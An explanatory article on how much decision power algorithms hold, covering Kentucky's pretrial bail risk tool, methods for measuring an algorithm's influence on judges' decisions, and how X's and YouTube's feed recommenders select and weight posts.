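# How much decision-making power algorithms already hold, from social media feeds to criminal justice

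## What does it mean for an algorithm to make a decision?

Every time someone opens Facebook, software selects and orders several hundred posts, and nobody approves the order before the user sees it. In many American courts, a judge reads a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again, and then sets bail, the conditions for leaving jail before trial.

People call both of these algorithmic decision-making. An algorithm is a fixed procedure for turning inputs into an output. A computer usually carries it out, but a clerk with a checklist can too. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) uses "decision" to mean the output of the procedure, so a credit rating counts as a decision even if a bank employee then approves or refuses the loan. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill put before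 the US Congress, similarly covers any computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making". Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, considers this definition vague enough to cover very different arrangements. Under definitions this broad, the feed and the bail score are the same kind of thing. They differ in what happens between the output and its effect on the person concerned, which is easier to see by following a decision from start to finish.

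### The steps of a decision

Before gathering any data, someone has to decide what the system should predict. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of extra-care programs for the sickest patients. Hospitals and insurers often choose whom to enroll with software that predicts future medical costs, because billing records contain costs and people assume that higher costs indicate greater need. Bail algorithms usually predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, based mostly on criminal history. For social media feeds, Meta's page *Facebook Feed AI system* (updated June 2026) lists predictions such as how likely a user is to scroll past a post, and data such as how long the user has spent on earlier posts.

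The system uses the data to compute a score that estimates how likely an outcome is. Liu and colleagues write this as R(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the probability that an outcome Y (say, a missed court date) occurs, given the recorded facts x about a person. The arithmetic can be simple. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the full risk tool that Kentucky used from 2011 to 2013, which has twelve yes-or-no questions. A pending case adds 7 points, the lack of a settled local address adds 2, and a prior felony conviction adds 1. Total scores range from 0 to 24. Most risk tools now in use belong to this older statistical tradition, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review that identified only one court or parole system with a more advanced machine-learning model.

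A score leads to action only when somebody attaches a rule to it. The rule can be a threshold t, so that the action is taken if R(x) > t and not otherwise. It can also be a ranking. Facebook's system computes a relevance score for about 500 posts and shows them in order of score, with some adjustment for variety. A ranking doesn't determine how many people get the thing being allocated, which usually depends on supply. Albright contrasts housing for homeless people, where officials work down a list ordered by vulnerability until the homes run out, with bail, which has no fixed supply. In bail, moving the threshold can change how many defendants have to pay as well as which ones.

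Some systems also recommend an action based on the score, and a person then reviews the recommendation. (Software that orders feeds is called a "recommender", which is a little misleading, since the order takes effect without anyone accepting it.) The reviewer often has information that the records lack. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention a defendant's remorse or a gang tattoo, as well as things that shouldn't count but sometimes do, such as the judge's own fatigue. A judge may also care about deterrence, which risk estimates don't address. A final decision against the recommendation is called an override, and it can take very little effort. Kentucky judges, who set bail over the phone, only had to give the court officer a reason, and the words "flight risk" were enough.

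The effect comes last, and it can differ from the decision. McKay recounts a case in which a Kentucky judge in 2018 set bail at $7,500 for a man facing drug and gun charges. The judge had decided on a sum of money, but the effect was detention, because the man could not pay. He spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

People choose the objective, the data, the threshold or ranking formula, and whether anyone can appeal. They make these choices in advance, for thousands or millions of cases at once, and they revise them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that platforms frequently change the weights in their ranking formulas. But no one at Meta chose to put a cousin's photograph third in a particular feed this morning. The system determined that position from the formula and the data. In the bail case, the tool determines the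 defendant's score, and the judge makes the remaining decisions.

An algorithm's output is advisory if a person can accept or reject it before anything happens, and binding if it takes effect unless someone later reverses it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares a financial program that can only recommend trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. The two programs could make identical forecasts and differ only in whether a person decides on the trades first.

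A binding output is still binding, rather than advisory, when people can appeal it only afterwards. Most of Facebook's controls also work only afterwards. A user can hide a post, or press "Show less" to lower the scores of similar posts for a while, but only once the system has shown the post. But a user who switches to the "Following" view, which lists posts from newest to oldest, removes the relevance ranking from the decision. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* describes much the same controls for Instagram.

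### Why a prediction is not yet a recommendation

Suppose a tool puts a defendant's chance of missing court at 35%. Is that high? Dyevre and Shahvaroughi pose nearly the same question and answer that choosing a threshold is a normative matter, not an empirical one. A lower threshold flags more of the people who would miss court, but also more of those who would have appeared.

The threshold for detention can depend on how someone weighs two errors. Let *a* be the harm of detaining someone who would have come to court, and *b* the harm of releasing someone who then stays away. Counting only these two errors, detention does less expected harm when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × a, where p is the probability that the defendant stays away. This happens when p is above a / (a + b). Someone who thinks the two errors equally bad would set the threshold at 50%. Someone who thinks needless detention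 four times as bad would set it at 80%, and someone with the opposite view at 20%. With the same prediction, the defendant with a 35% risk goes home under the first two thresholds and to jail under the third. Liu and colleagues name this weighing of errors as one source of thresholds and budgets as the other. If a program has a hundred places, the threshold is the score of the hundredth person in the ranking.

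Kentucky did something close to this experiment when it changed its law in June 2011. Its officers grouped point totals into low risk (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) and high (14 to 24), and before the change a judge might hear the level without a recommendation. The legislature then recommended release without money bail for everyone below 14 points, while the scoring stayed the same. About 90% of cases fell below that cut-off, but judges had previously granted release without money bail in only 32%. Albright estimates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing, and that a cut-off of 2 would have meant the state wanted them to set money bail more often.

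A defendant with a pending case (7 points), an old misdemeanor conviction (2 points) and no other points scores 9. Suppose a rule recommends release without money bail for scores below a cutoff and money bail for all other scores. It would recommend release without money bail for this defendant if the cutoff were 14, and money bail if it were 4. (The real law was milder and made no recommendation for high-risk cases.) Albright calls a recommendation a "normative mapping" from predictions to actions. In Kentucky, the recommendation alone raised release without money bail by 30 to 40% among cases near the cutoff.

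The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk tool that courts in many American counties use, is designed on paper to keep the score separate from the decision. The *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the national initiative that supports the tool's users, says the PSA alone recommends nothing. Local policymakers draw up a grid that matches scores to levels of supervision, and the judge decides. Early sites matched scores and charges to a recommended decision. The newer grid applies only after a judge has decided on release, and the initiative's *Responsible Use of the PSA* urges courts to remove any recommendation of detention. It also advises against coloring the high-score boxes red or orange, which might alarm judges. Liu and colleagues note that one PSA decision grid has circulated widely without any clear account of where its thresholds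 came from.

The action taken when a score crosses the threshold can also vary. Courts use the same predictions to inform detention decisions and to assign supervised release, which means electronic monitoring in Cook County, Illinois, and meant counselors and social services in a pilot program in Queens, New York. Courts can't tell from a defendant's risk of missing court whether detention, electronic monitoring or counseling would help.

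### Four settings, from no algorithm to a binding rule

Albright ranks four settings from least to most reliant on algorithms. The last column of the table adds the cases from this section.

| Setting | What the human decision-maker receives | What settles the single case | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing from an algorithm | The person's judgment | A judge setting bail without a risk tool |
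| 2 | A prediction | The person's judgment | Kentucky bail before June 2011 |
| 3 | A prediction and a recommendation | The person's judgment | Kentucky bail after June 2011, for low and moderate risk |
| 4 | Nothing to approve | A rule based on the algorithm | The order of posts in a Facebook feed |

The algorithm's output is advisory in settings 2 and 3 and binding in setting 4. Most discussion of "the algorithm" in court does not distinguish setting 2 from setting 3. Albright criticizes much of the research for the same problem, because it confuses the effect of new information with the effect of official advice.

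The scale describes how an institution has set up its decisions, but practice can differ greatly from the setup. Liu and colleagues cite a large pilot study in which a tool suggested the best employment program for each jobseeker and the caseworkers largely ignored it. The pilot was designed as setting 3 but worked more like setting 1. Practice can also shift toward setting 4, as when a judge signs whatever the algorithm recommends without opening the file.

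An algorithm's decision power is the extent to which an outcome depends on its output rather than on a person's separate judgment. The term makes sense only in relation to a specific outcome. For example, Facebook's ranking algorithm has nearly all the decision power over which post appears first in the default feed, but much less over whether the user reads it.

### Two meanings of agency

Some writers object to saying that software decides anything. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (Rehak, 2025) argues that agency requires an intention of one's own and, ultimately, responsibility, whereas an AI system carries out a purpose set by others. On this view, talk of machines that decide diverts attention from the companies and authorities that deploy them. The worry about responsibility is fair, and Kentucky is an example, because legislators picked the number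 14. Still, one can hold the legislators responsible and also ask how many defendants' bail depended on that number. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) shares the concern but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that people who rule out in advance that an algorithm can have agency will not notice when they are giving up their own.

Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for both decision power and goal-directedness, the extent to which a system selects its outputs for their effects on the world. Chan and colleagues make a similar distinction. They treat agency as a matter of degree and list "directness of impact" among its ingredients, meaning how far a system affects the world with no human in between. They separately list how far a system acts as if built to achieve a measurable objective. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel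 likewise grade autonomy, causal impact and goal complexity on separate scales.

A points table can have a great deal of decision power and no goal-directedness. If a law kept everyone with 14 points or more in jail and sent everyone else home, with no judge involved, Kentucky's table would have as much decision power over detention as anything could. It would still have no goal-directedness, because a pending case adds 7 points whatever happens to the defendant, and nothing in the table compares one result with another. It would also fail the test that *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts from earlier work, which is whether a system would change its policy if it were aware that its decisions affected the world differently. Conversely, a program might search through thousands of trading plans for the most profitable one and have almost no decision power, because its owner reads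 the plans and rejects most of them.

Many systems are harder to classify. A thermostat switches the heating on and off to hold a temperature, which looks like a small goal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) uses the thermostat to argue that the classification depends on where an observer draws the system's boundary and what the observer takes its goal to be. A feed is hard to classify for the same reason. Its ranking formula alone, with fixed weights, looks much like the points table, but the formula and the engineers who keep adjusting it together make up a system that has the company's goal.

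## How can an algorithm's share of a decision be measured?

An algorithm can have more or less power over a decision, and people have tried to quantify it. Engineers grade a system by its design. Researchers count how often people follow its output, or withhold or alter that output in experiments. These methods can give very different answers about the same system.

### Levels of automation

The oldest method comes from underwater engineering. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and how much of that work a computer can take over. The list below gives their ten levels of automation in simplified wording.

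| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
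| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Acts without regard to the person |

Kentucky's bail recommendations after 2011 were at level 4, since the tool suggested one option and left the decision to the judge. The biggest change comes between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the computer acts only if the person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the person objects in time. Level 6 is still advisory on paper, but how much control the person has depends heavily on the time limit. Someone with an hour to veto one action has a real choice, which they would not have with two seconds to veto forty. From level 7 up, the computer acts without waiting for anyone, and the levels differ mainly in what the person finds out.

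The scale also assumes a single operator, which fits a submersible better than a social network. A Facebook user sees the order of posts after it has taken effect, which is level 7. An engineer at Meta would have to look up that order, which is closer to level 8.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) rates the level of automation separately for four stages of a task: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Facebook's feed is highly automated at all four. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) studied a court where only the analysis for bail decisions was almost fully automated. Clerks searched online records, a fixed formula turned what they found into scores and a recommendation, and a judge then decided. Whether bail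 is automated in that court therefore depends on the stage.

Levels describe how a system is set up, but people may use it differently in practice, as the caseworkers who largely ignored their tool did. Checking this requires examining their decisions.

### Agreement and overrides

The simplest thing to count is how often the decision matches the recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, write D(1) for the decision a judge makes after seeing the output, and D(0) for the decision the same judge would make in the same case without it. If R is the recommendation, then

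agreement = P(D(1) = R),

where P stands for the share of cases. When there are only two possible decisions, every case without agreement is an override.

In a hypothetical court, a tool recommends either releasing a defendant or setting money bail, and the judge overrides it in 26% of cases. If the court made the recommendations binding, 26% of decisions would change, so the override rate measures the judge's effect on the decisions. It doesn't measure the tool's effect on the judge, which would require some idea of what the judge would have decided without it.

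A judge and an algorithm can agree often even if the algorithm has no influence. Suppose the judge never sees the tool's recommendations. If the tool recommends release in 90% of cases and the judge independently releases 90% of defendants, they will agree on release in 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9) and on bail in another 1% (0.1 × 0.1), for a total of 82% agreement by chance. Agreement would probably be higher in a real court, because both use the defendant's criminal record.

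In Kentucky, the new recommendations overlapped unusually little with what judges were already doing. Before 2011, judges there had granted release without money bail so rarely that at most 36% of the recommendations (32 of every 90) could have matched their existing practice.

### Showing the output to some judges and not others

The obvious remedy is to subtract the agreement that would have occurred anyway:

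net influence = P(D(1) = R) − P(D(0) = R).

Measuring how much an algorithm's output changes a judge's decisions requires a recommendation for every case, including those in which the judge doesn't see it. Nobody can observe the same judge deciding the same case both with and without the output, so researchers show it in a random selection of cases and compare those with the rest. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge received the tool's printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing it raised the judge's agreement with the tool by about 5.6 percentage points.

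Suppose the invented court runs such a trial, and agreement is 68% without the output and 74% with it. The tool's net influence is then 6 percentage points, but the share of decisions it changed could be almost ten times as large.

To see why, let *u* be the share of cases in which the output moves the judge toward the recommendation, and *v* the share in which it moves the judge away from it. Cases of the first sort raise agreement and cases of the second sort lower it, so

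u − v = 0.74 − 0.68 = 0.06.

The share of decisions changed is u + v, which equals 0.06 + 2v. Its minimum is 6%, when v = 0.

The share changed is largest when v is as large as possible. Cases that move away from the output would have been agreements without it and end as disagreements, so v can't exceed 0.68, the share that would have been agreements, or 0.26, the share that end as disagreements. The share changed is therefore at most 0.06 + 2 × 0.26 = 0.58. In that extreme case, all 32% of decisions that would have gone against the tool change to match it, while 26% that would have matched it change to go against it. Agreement still rises from 68% to 74%.

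For any two agreement rates, p₀ without the output and p₁ with it, the same reasoning gives

|p₁ − p₀| ≤ share changed ≤ min(p₀ + p₁, 2 − p₀ − p₁).

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) derives bounds of this kind for a related quantity, the share of people whom a new policy or product leaves worse off. In one of the paper's examples, the click rate is 50% for both the old and new versions of a website. The new version may have affected nobody, or it may have gained every user who would not have clicked on the old one and lost every user who would have. A trial with more users can't show which happened, because each user sees only one version. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) likewise notes that randomization reveals the two averages but not how the two outcomes pair up within individuals.

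Splitting the cases into groups can narrow the range. Suppose half of the invented court's cases involve minor charges and half involve serious ones. When the judge sees the output, agreement falls from 98% to 96% in the minor cases and rises from 38% to 52% in the serious ones. The overall rates are still 68% and 74%, but the share of decisions changed must lie between 2% and 6% for minor charges and between 14% and 90% for serious ones. Averaging the two halves gives a range of 8% to 48%. Kallus shows that finer groups generally tighten the bounds but rarely make them meet.

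Another way is to make an assumption about how people respond to advice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, consider what a manager would do about a job applicant if the algorithm recommended hiring, recommended rejection or gave no recommendation. The manager has two choices in each situation, so there are eight possible patterns, which they sort into four types. Someone who ignores the algorithm makes the same choice in all three situations. Someone who complies follows either recommendation, and a defier does the opposite. The last type makes one choice without a recommendation and the other choice after either recommendation.

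McLaughlin and Spiess then rule out the last two types, arguing that such behavior is hard to explain unless the algorithm is bad or the manager's incentives are perverse. If they are right, advice never moves anyone away from what it recommends, so v is zero and the tool in the invented court changed exactly 6% of decisions.

That assumption seems reasonable for a bare recommendation, but weaker when the recommendation comes with other material. Imai and colleagues report that the Dane County printout also listed the defendant's criminal history. A judge could read a recommendation to release, notice an old conviction further down the page, and set bail.

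A court could also ask judges to write down a provisional decision before they open the printout, then directly count the changes in both directions. The count might be too low, because people who have committed themselves to an answer may be slower to give it up.

### Changing the output, the threshold or the whole system

Withholding the output can also understate how much decisions depend on it. If the judge in the invented court started signing every recommendation unread, agreement would rise to 100%, but net influence would be only 32 points, because in 68% of cases the judge would have reached the same result alone. Yet every decision would depend on the output, because the judge would have signed the opposite recommendation too.

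The test that comes closest to measuring an algorithm's power over a judge's decisions is to change its recommendations and see whether the decisions change with them. They would change in every case if the judge signs whatever the algorithm recommends, and in none if the judge never reads the recommendations.

Courts can hardly give judges random recommendations about real defendants, but moving a threshold creates a similar experiment. Kentucky defendants with 13 and 14 points were nearly alike but fell on opposite sides of the 2011 cutoff, so comparing them shows how the recommendation affected judges' decisions there. The effect could be different for a defendant with 2 points, whom most judges might have released anyway.

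Moving a threshold also changes what a recommendation means. If an algorithm recommends hiring everybody, a manager learns nothing from its recommendation of a particular applicant. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore assume that a person's response to a recommendation depends on the whole rule, how the institution explains it, and the person's experience with it. They tested different rules in an online experiment where participants made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with the help of a randomly assigned algorithm. Participants did best with an algorithm built on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are unsure. With it, they did better than people working without help and better than any of the algorithms would have done alone.

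Even a large effect does not show why people changed their minds. A recommendation may give a judge new information, or it may make an error seem worse if the judge has gone against the recommendation. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models the second possibility as an extra penalty for such errors. A judge who thinks needless detention and a missed court date are equally bad will detain anyone whose risk of missing court is above 50%. If the tool recommends detention, and a missed court date would seem twice as bad after going against the tool, the threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 2), or 33%. The judge will then detain a defendant with a 40% risk who would otherwise have been released, despite having learned nothing new about the defendant. To separate the two effects, an experiment needs one group that sees nothing, one that sees only the score, and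 one that sees both the score and the recommendation.

None of this works for a feed, because a feed has no D(0). Posts have to appear in some order, so without a ranking formula there would be nothing to show. Researchers instead compare the system with a simpler one, such as newest first or most popular first. Economists have done this for Netflix's recommendations.

The result depends largely on which simpler system is used for comparison. Suppose the relevance ranking shares four of its first ten posts with the newest-first order and seven with a popularity ranking. The relevance ranking then accounts for six of the ten posts by the first comparison and three by the second. Both figures are correct, but neither measures the influence of "the algorithm" as such, since a popularity ranking is an algorithm too.

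The same method can measure how much a tool's complexity matters. If one question about pending cases reproduced 90% of a twelve-question tool's recommendations, the other eleven would affect at most 10% of decisions, even if judges followed every recommendation.

### The effort needed to escape

People affected by an algorithm may care less about averages than about how hard its results are to escape. Rakova and Chowdhury (2019), in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, propose a measure of this for recommenders called the barrier to exit. It is meant to capture how much effort a user must make before the system detects that their tastes have changed.

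They worked with ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. For each user and each category of film, they calculate a revealed preference in every period by multiplying each rating by the film's relevance to the category and adding up the results:

c = Σ (relevance × rating).

They then set an upper and a lower limit, two standard deviations above and below the recent average. A user whose revealed preference for violent films falls from above the upper limit to below the lower one has changed tastes. The barrier to exit is the sum of the values of c along the way. If c is 6, 5 and 4 in the periods between the two limits, those periods add 15 to the barrier, compared with 5 for a user who needs only one period in between, with a c of 5.

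These numbers are calculated from the user's behavior and don't account for the recommendations the user saw, which MovieLens does not publish. Someone who slowly loses interest in violent films for private reasons will have a high barrier to exit even if the recommender adapts at once. Rakova and Chowdhury call the measure a proxy and acknowledge that a full analysis would have to simulate counterfactual worlds. They also warn that it is meant for individual users and does not generalize easily across many users.

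Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, measured the barrier to exit for many users with Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. It grew by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over the twenty years, after adjusting for how many books each person rated. This is only weak evidence that the recommender's control grew. The measure can be calculated only for people who rate many books and whose tastes have visibly changed, which left about 50,000 users, roughly 0.1% of the total. Amazon's recommender also relies on browsing and purchases, which the ratings don't include. Rystrøm concedes that the study offers no "smoking gun". The study also has no comparison group of readers who chose their books without a recommender, and their tastes might have become slower to change as well.

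For most systems it would be more informative to record the steps a person must take to depart from the algorithm's output. A Kentucky judge needed only two words to override it, and a Facebook user can leave the ranked feed by switching to another view. A defendant who can't pay bail has to get a court to reconsider, and stays in jail in the meantime. Because the judge and the defendant face very different barriers in the same case, anyone measuring effort has to specify whose effort they mean.

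### What a single trial can miss

Trials like the one in the invented court can understate a tool's influence, because they compare cases that the same judge decides during the same months. Suppose that before the tool arrived, the judge's decisions would have matched its recommendations in 60% of cases. After a year of reading printouts, the judge gives more weight to missed court dates, even in cases without a printout. Agreement is now 68% without the printout and 74% with it. The trial measures an effect of 6 points, although the tool has raised agreement by 14 points.

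Ben-Michael and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a judge's decision does not depend on whether earlier cases came with a printout. They limit their analysis to first arrests to make the assumption more credible, and they cite some evidence consistent with it. But this restriction may not remove the effect of a habit that the judge carries from one defendant to the next. McLaughlin and Spiess allow for such habits in their notation, which distinguishes the decision a person makes when an existing algorithm gives no recommendation from the decision the same person would make if there were no algorithm.

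Changes to thresholds and institutions raise the same problem on a larger scale. A trial holds the threshold fixed, so it can't show what happens when a legislature moves it. If a county hires supervision officers because the tool sorts defendants into levels of supervision, judges gain an alternative to jail in every case, whether or not they see a printout. Prosecutors may start to ask for bail only when the score is high. Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and an experiment that varies one printout at a time will miss much of that change.

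Researchers could randomize whole courthouses instead of individual cases, and compare each courthouse with its own past. That would include the tool's effects on shared habits and local policies. But a state has far fewer courthouses than cases, so the estimate would be much less precise. A small effect in a case-by-case trial is good evidence that seeing the tool's printout in one more case makes little difference to a judge who already knows the tool, but much weaker evidence about what would have happened if the court had never adopted it.

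### One index or several measures?

All the measures so far describe the typical case. An algorithm's decision power also depends on how many cases it affects, what is at stake in each, and whether anyone can undo the result. If the invented court hears 2,000 cases a year, a net influence of 6 points amounts to 120 decisions. If people open a feed a billion times a day and a new formula changes the top post 1% of the time, it changes ten million top posts a day. A user can scroll past a post, but nobody can give back the 83 days that one Kentucky defendant spent in jail before trial.

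Combining all this into one number would let regulators rank systems and give engineers a target to design for. *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems* (Varshney, 2020) proposes a measure of this kind. It would use the Index of Autonomous Functioning, a psychological questionnaire, to measure how well a recommender respects autonomy. The questionnaire's three parts cover whether people act in line with their own values, whether they take an interest in their own experience, and how far they resist outside control. Averaging many users' answers would produce a score for the system. That score could be useful for studying how a recommender affects its users, but it is an inadequate measure of decision power, because someone can feel entirely free while a formula chooses everything on their screen.

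An index of decision power could instead multiply the number of decisions changed by the stakes of each. In the example, the court's tool changes 120 bail decisions in a year, and the feed's algorithm changes ten million top posts in a day. The court ranks higher only if one bail decision counts for more than about 83,000 top posts. No experiment can supply that weight, and whoever sets it determines the ranking. The break-even weight also depends on the tool's influence, which is uncertain. If the tool really changed 58% of decisions, the break-even weight would be about 8,600 posts.

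Averaging automation levels is no better, because systems that give the computer different roles in a decision can have the same average. A system at level 9 for gathering and analyzing information and level 1 for choosing and carrying out the action has an average of 5, and a person makes every decision unaided. A system at level 5 in all four stages has the same average, but a person approves what the computer proposes.

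A single number does work when the cases are alike. A county that is choosing between two bail tools can compare their net influence on the same judges and the same kinds of defendants, because the stakes and the barriers are the same for both. Rystrøm describes the underlying dilemma: a measure has to fit its setting to mean anything, but only a measure that works across settings allows comparison. For systems as different as a bail tool and a feed, a profile of separate measures keeps the information that an index would lose. The two invented systems would look like this:

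| Measure | Bail tool | Feed |
|---|---|---|
| Level of automation when choosing the action | 4 | 7 or 8 |
| Agreement | 74% | 100% by design |
| Net influence of showing the output | 6 points | Undefined |
| Decisions changed by showing it | 6% to 58% | Undefined |
| Effect of a simpler system | Up to 10% of recommendations change | 3 or 6 of the first 10 posts change |
| Effort to escape | A few words for the judge, a new hearing for the defendant | A change of view |
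| Number of cases | 2,000 a year | A billion a day |
| Stakes in one case | Days or months in jail | A few seconds of attention |
| Reversibility | None for time already served | High for the order of posts |

The undefined entries would be a problem for any formula that combines the rows. To fill them in, someone would have to decide what a feed without an algorithm looks like, and the resulting values would depend more on that choice than on the feed itself.

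## How does a feed or video recommender choose what a person sees?

A recommender usually builds a feed when someone opens the app. It gathers posts or videos that might suit the user, predicts how the user would respond to each one, combines the predictions for each item into a single score, and then filters and reorders the list. Most major platforms use some version of this design, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute.

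X, formerly Twitter, is the best-documented example because it has published so much of its code. Twitter released a first version in March 2023. In January 2026, X released the code of a rebuilt system, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised monthly updates (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*). A much larger release followed on August 13, 2026. Antipov's Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) lists the numbers in that release that X uses to rank posts.

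### Gathering candidates

The division of labor goes back at least to YouTube's 2016 design. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes two neural networks, programs that learn their own formulas from examples. A fast network cut millions of videos to a few hundred, mainly by using the person's viewing history. A slower one then ranked those using much more information about each video. Running the slower network on every video would have taken far too long.

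Twitter reported in 2023 that people posted roughly 500 million tweets a day and that its recommender picked about 1,500 candidates for each request. On average, it said, half of the tweets in the finished feed came from accounts the user followed.

X gets candidate posts from two main sources, according to the guide to its current code (X, 2026). Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the user follows. Phoenix searches the rest of the site. One of its networks turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and Phoenix looks for the posts whose lists best match the user's. It measures the match by multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. If a user's list is (0.9, 0.1), a post with (0.8, 0.2) gets 0.74 and a post with (0.1, 0.9) gets 0.18. Real lists are much longer; even the small demonstration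 model that X released in May 2026 uses 256 numbers.

Before ranking, the system drops duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from blocked accounts or with muted words. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, JOPR's AI-assisted reading of the August code, reports that a few thousand candidates enter the process, the system selects 50 after ranking, and 35 reach the user. The system selects 15 extra because later checks remove some posts.

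The gathering step has much of the power over what appears because it excludes nearly everything on the site, and no later step can bring back a post it missed.

### Predicting the user's responses

For each remaining candidate, a ranking model estimates the probability of various responses from the user, such as liking it, replying to it, reposting it, blocking its author, or reporting it. X's May 2026 guide lists 15 such responses. JOPR counted about sixty predictions in the August code, while Mick counted 31 in December in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, also an AI-assisted reading. The two may be counting different things. Some predictions are amounts, such as how many seconds the user will spend on a post, and some currently don't affect the order.

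In 2023, Twitter used a neural network with about 48 million adjustable numbers to make ten predictions per tweet. The network's inputs were thousands of "features", or facts computed about the user and the tweet. X has since replaced that network with a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, adapted from its sister company's Grok-1. The new model takes as input the sequence of the user's recent likes, replies and other actions. X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature", so engineers no longer have to guess which facts about a user might matter.

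The model evaluates each post separately from the other candidates, so a post gets the same predictions whatever else is in the pool, and X can reuse them. JOPR found that the system stores up to 750 ranked candidates for three minutes, so a quick refresh can produce a feed much like the last one.

### Combining the predictions into one value

These probabilities don't yet put the posts in order, because a user may be more likely to like one post and more likely to reply to another. X gives each response a weight and adds up the results:

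value = Σ (weight × predicted probability).

Suppose the model predicts a 0.20 chance that the user will like post A and a 0.01 chance of a reply. For post B, the chances are 0.05 and 0.04. With a weight of 1 for a like and 10 for a reply,

A = 1 × 0.20 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.30

B = 1 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.45

and B goes first. If the reply weight is 3 instead, A wins by 0.23 to 0.17. The order flips where a reply counts five times as much as a like. The weights play much the same part here as the threshold does in bail.

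Antipov gives these weights from the August 2026 release:

| Predicted response | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Opening the post | 0.4 |
| Opening an outside link | 0.2 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Pressing "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
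| Reporting the post | −234 |

With these weights, B scores 0.225 and A scores 0.15, so B ranks higher. But if the model also predicted a 0.2% chance that the user would press "Not interested" on B, B's score would drop by 0.086 and A would rank higher.

The weights in the list multiply predictions about what one viewer will do, and the formula doesn't count what other people have done. A mistaken claim that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5) spread quickly after the release, and Social Media Today similarly described replies as worth "around 5 points per action". X added a note to the code the next day to explain that the weights apply to predictions. According to the note, the probability of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. If a user has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the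 value and the report subtracts only 0.012.

A weight therefore reflects both how much X values a response and how rare the response is, so it is hard to infer the company's priorities from the table. Copying a link may have a weight of 20 because X wants people to share posts elsewhere, or partly because few people copy links.

X's weights have also changed a great deal. In the first published version, from 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets or 54 likes, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, a post from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics. Twitter soon halved the reply weight from 27 to 13.5, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. By August 2026, a reply counted as much as ten likes. Comparisons across the years are rough because the models behind the probabilities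 changed too.

Mick tracked the weight on "Not interested" through the autumn of 2026. It went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. The first two changes each made the weight exactly 10% more negative, which looks more like staff adjusting a setting than a model fitting data.

Companies can also change what they predict. YouTube's 2016 system ranked videos by expected viewing time, because ranking by clicks favored videos that people opened and soon abandoned. Suppose one video has a 10% chance of being clicked and people who click watch for one minute on average, while another has a 4% chance and people who click watch for five. Their expected viewing times are 0.1 and 0.2 minutes, so the second video ranks higher.

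### Filtering and reordering

X adjusts the values again before it settles the order. If one author has several posts in the pool, the highest keeps its full value. A post with k others by the same author above it has its value multiplied by

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ,

which works out at 62.5% for the author's second post, about 44% for the third and never less than 25%. Posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow lose a quarter of their value. So do replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow.

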